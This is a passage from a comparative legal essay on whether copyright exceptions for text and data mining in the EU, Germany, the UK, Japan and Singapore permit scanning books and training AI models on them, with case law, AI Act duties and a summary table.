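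Both exceptions cover copying, but not distributing copies or communicating a work to the public. A developer that releases weights containing much of the novel therefore needs another defense for the release. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich court accepted that the mining exception covers preparing training data but not keeping the lyrics in the model.

### A notice on paper

Opt-outs usually concern websites, where a crawler can check a robots.txt file for what it may not collect, but a printed novel has no such file. Article 4 requires an "appropriate" reservation and gives machine-readable means as the example for content that is publicly available online. In other cases, according to the directive's preamble, a contract or a unilateral declaration may be appropriate. A sentence on the copyright page is a unilateral declaration, so it may be an appropriate way to opt out a printed book.

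Some publishers already print notices restricting AI use of their books. The copyright page of *Generative KI in der Rechtsberatung* (Garling, Niemann and Roßmann, 2026), a German handbook on using generative AI in legal practice, requires consent for text and data mining and forbids AI training on the book. German law supports such notices. Section 44b, as quoted in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), requires a machine-readable reservation only for works "accessible online". A printed notice may therefore remove a developer's main defense in Germany, even though it has little legal effect in the United States.

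The position is less clear if the publisher also sells the novel as an e-book. The developer could argue that the work is then accessible online and that only a machine-readable reservation counts. I think the publisher has the better argument against a developer that copied the paper book, because that developer had the printed notice and made it searchable by scanning it.

The law is less clear for an older paperback with no notice. Its publisher might announce on its website in 2026 that it reserves mining rights in everything it has ever published. Article 4 refers to reserving the use of works, not of particular copies, so the announcement could cover a paperback printed in 1994. But a buyer of used books may have no practical way to find the announcement, and a court could decide that such a reservation isn't appropriate. The European court has not settled this.

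A public register of reserved titles, searchable by ISBN, would solve most of the problem. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, Biga (2026) favors the European opt-out over requiring a license for every work, but only if reservations use clear, standard, machine-readable forms. Authors may fairly object that any opt-out makes them work to protect rights they already own.

### Kneschke's photograph

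The leading German case on these exceptions concerns LAION's copying of a photograph by Robert Kneschke. LAION, a German nonprofit, publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a description. According to the German Federal Court of Justice's account, reproduced by CEPIC, LAION downloaded the images in 2021, used software to check whether each one matched its description, and discarded the poor matches. It published the links and descriptions but not the images. The copy of Kneschke's photograph was a preview from a stock agency whose website barred "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

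Kneschke sued in Hamburg and lost twice. In September 2024 the regional court ruled that the research exception covered the download. It also suggested that an opt-out in ordinary language could be machine-readable, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*. In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the result under both the research exception and the general one. It held that an opt-out from the general exception must be machine-readable, and found that Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could read the agency's sentence. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the judges saw no way to opt out of research mining.

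This makes the validity of an opt-out depend on the technology available at the time. The agency's sentence, which software could not interpret in 2021, might be easy to interpret in 2026, when a language model can read a whole page of terms. Courts elsewhere have not agreed on a test. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* reports that an Amsterdam court wanted a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice, while a Danish court accepted a ban written in a policy on a public web page.

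The appeals court's reasoning helps the developer with its word table, because the court treated comparing a picture with its caption as analysis in its own right. The reasoning helps less with training, because the judges had already found one analysis that satisfied the statute and did not need to decide whether the later training of generative models was another. LAION also kept no collection of images comparable to the developer's library of scans.

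The German Federal Court of Justice scheduled its hearing of Kneschke's appeal for September 3, 2026. Six days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the German court was poised to send questions on data mining, opt-outs and research to the European court, and that officials in Brussels were reviewing whether the copyright rules needed reform.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

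*Like Company v. Google* is the first case about generative AI to reach the European court. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites, one of which reported that a singer hoped to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), when someone asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarize the article, its answer described a 25-meter pool and critics of the project, neither of which was in the article. Like Company sued over this kind of answer and over the alleged use of its articles in training. Like Company relies on a special European right for press publishers, not on copyright.

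Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. He considered the training questions hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He answered them anyway. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks the mining exception generally permits training language models on protected works.

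In reaching that view, Szpunar first found that training involves reproducing the works, so a developer needs the exception. He then applied the three-step test, a European rule that limits exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm its owner's interests. He saw no such conflict or harm from training.

*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that developers still may not collect from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as an opt-out, and would accept a reservation in a website's terms if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

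The best argument against him concerns substitution. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, by Dornis and Lucchi, argues that whether a model's output replaces the original works should matter under the three-step test. This resembles Judge Chhabria's market dilution theory, which has a firmer place in European law than its critics allow, since the test explicitly refers to exploitation and prejudice. The reply is that the European legislature already chose opting out as the remedy for authors who fear replacement.

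Szpunar thinks chatbots remain free to use facts in their answers. In his view, whether an answer counts as a reproduction of an article depends on whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall, and whether the answer recognizably reuses the article's expression so fully that nobody needs the original. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet Szpunar's test.

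The opinion does not bind the court, and Szpunar called some of his views on the hypothetical questions provisional. The judges had begun deliberating by November 3 but had set no date for judgment. If they agree that the training questions are inadmissible, they may decide the case without ruling on training, and the German referral could then become the more important case for books.

### Duties under the AI Act

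The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, on the European market. They must have a policy for complying with European copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs (Article 53(1)(c)). They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of what they trained on (Article 53(1)(d)). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Wolters Kluwer notes.

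The act exempts many open-source models from some technical paperwork, but their developers must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary. Scanning books in California may not avoid these duties either, because under the act's preamble, any company selling a model in Europe should respect opt-outs wherever it trained the model. A preamble cannot by itself impose European copyright law on California, so the developer's strongest argument is that American law governs the scanning. The developer may still have to explain to European regulators what it does when it finds an opt-out on a book's copyright page.

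The novelist might not learn from the summary that the developer used her book. The act's preamble calls for a broad account, such as a list of the main collections, so the summary might list only "purchased printed books." The copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice is mostly about crawling the web and gives little guidance on notices printed in books.

The act's drafting supports Szpunar on training, because requiring AI developers to obey an opt-out from the mining exception would make little sense if the exception never applied to AI training. But the act leaves copyright law unchanged, so the requirement is evidence that legislators assumed the exception applied and doesn't create a new permission.

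### The United Kingdom's research exception

Section 29A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, if the sole purpose is noncommercial research. The researcher normally has to acknowledge the source. Copyright owners cannot opt out, and contract terms that prohibit the copying are unenforceable.

A doctoral student could therefore buy the novel, scan it and publish the frequency table. The section sets no deadline for deleting the scan, but the student infringes by using it for another purpose or giving it to someone else without permission. A company building a commercial model can't use this exception, even if it buys the books. British law has no open-ended fair use defense, only "fair dealing" for listed purposes such as criticism and noncommercial research, so the company needs a license to scan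 and train in Britain.

The UK briefly recognized something like a right to change formats. From October 2014, regulations let individuals make copies of works they had bought, for their own private use, such as putting a CD on a phone. They would not have covered a company's library of scans. The High Court quashed the regulations in 2015 because the government had not adequately justified its conclusion that copyright owners needed no compensation.

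In December 2024 the UK government proposed an exception for commercial text and data mining that rightsholders could opt out of, broadly similar to the EU's Article 4. Only about 3% of respondents who used the consultation's online form backed the proposal, while 88% wanted licenses in all cases. These respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent the public, but their opposition was strong enough to change the government's position. In a March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and wanted more evidence before changing the law. The research exception therefore stayed as narrow as before.

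British law is also uncertain for models trained abroad, the subject of Getty's appeal against Stability AI.

### Copying without enjoyment in Japan

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, permits any use of a work, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments it expresses or to let others enjoy them. Data analysis is one of the listed examples. Reading the novel counts as enjoyment in this sense, even if it makes the reader sad, but using a program to count its words does not.

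The article covers commercial use and has no opt-out. It does not list lawful access as a condition, so a purchase matters less than in Europe or Singapore. But a proviso removes the permission if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, considering the kind of work, its purpose and how it is used.

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs interpreted both parts in 2024 guidance, which does not bind courts. The clearest case of unreasonable harm is copying, without paying, a database that its owner sells for data analysis. For example, if a publisher sold a cleaned digital collection of novels to AI companies, a developer that copied it without paying could not rely on Article 30-4. The developer with the paperback is in a better position because it copied a product made for readers. A copyright owner's objection to AI training does not by itself trigger the proviso.

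The agency did not think that a large number of new works in a similar style would by itself be unreasonable harm, though some of its advisers disagreed. Judge Alsup took a similar position on competition from new works. The permission also does not apply if a developer trains a model partly so that users can enjoy the expression in particular works. It would not cover a thriller-writing program that the developer tunes to reproduce passages from the novel, but it would normally cover a general chatbot. The agency also thinks a developer is more likely to be responsible for infringement if it knowingly collects books from a pirate site.

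Japanese courts have also dealt directly with destructive scanning. Companies offered to cut up and scan customers' books for reading on tablets. Several authors, including the crime novelist Keigo Higashino, sued, and the Intellectual Property High Court ruled for them in 2014. Customers could scan their own books for private reading, but a business could not claim that privilege when it did the scanning, even though the customers had bought the books. A developer scans for analysis rather than reading, so it can instead invoke Article 30-4, but it loses that protection if its staff start using the scans as a reading library.

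Article 30-4 sets no deadline for deleting copies. It also does not void contracts, so general contract law decides whether an e-book store can hold a customer to a ban on training.

### Singapore's bar on contracting out

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 fits the running example best. Section 243 defines computational data analysis to include using a work as an example to improve how a program handles that type of data, and it gives the example of training a program to recognize images. Section 244 permits copying a work for such analysis or to prepare the work for it. Scanning a paperback so that software can process it clearly counts as preparation.

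The developer needs lawful access to the copy it starts from. The statute's examples of unlawful access are getting around a paywall and breaking a database's terms of use, except terms that the act makes void. The starting copy must also not infringe copyright, with narrow exceptions, such as when the user did not know that it was infringing. The paperback meets both conditions, while a file knowingly taken from a pirate library normally meets neither.

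Singapore's exception covers commercial use, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Section 187 voids any contract term to the extent that it would exclude or restrict what section 244 permits. A "no AI training" clause would therefore fail there, even if the buyer had clicked to accept it. This goes further than European law, which overrides contracts for research mining but not for commercial mining. Publishers can still charge for access, but they can reasonably complain that the rule prevents them from selling a cheap copy for reading and a more expensive one for training, much as ProCD charged different prices for its two licenses.

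Section 244 allows the developer to make, store and keep a copy, with no time limit. But the developer may use the copy only for computational data analysis, and may supply it to others only to verify the results or for collaborative research. It could show the scan to a researcher who doubts the figure of 212 harbors, but it could not sell the cleaned text to another company. If the weights contain most of the novel, publishing them looks like supplying a copy to the public, which the exception does not allow.

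### The rules side by side

The table adds American law for comparison. "Company" means a developer training a commercial model.

| System | Does buying the copy matter? | Can the owner opt out? | Can a contract forbid the use? | How long can the user keep copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, fair use | Yes for the scan, less for training | No | Sometimes; courts disagree | No fixed limit; depends on the purpose |
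| EU, company | Yes, as proof of lawful access | Yes; the rules for printed books are unsettled | Yes | As long as mining requires |
| EU, research organization | Yes, as proof of lawful access | No | No | As long as research requires, including checking results |
| UK, noncommercial research | Yes, as proof of lawful access | No | No | No fixed limit, but only for that research |
| UK, company | No; it needs a license | No need to; the owner can refuse a license | Yes, through the license | As the license provides |
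| Japan | Not a condition, though knowingly using pirate sites adds risk | No, but unreasonable harm ends the permission | Unsettled | No fixed limit, but not for reading |
| Singapore | Yes, as proof of lawful access | No | No | No fixed limit, but only for analysis |
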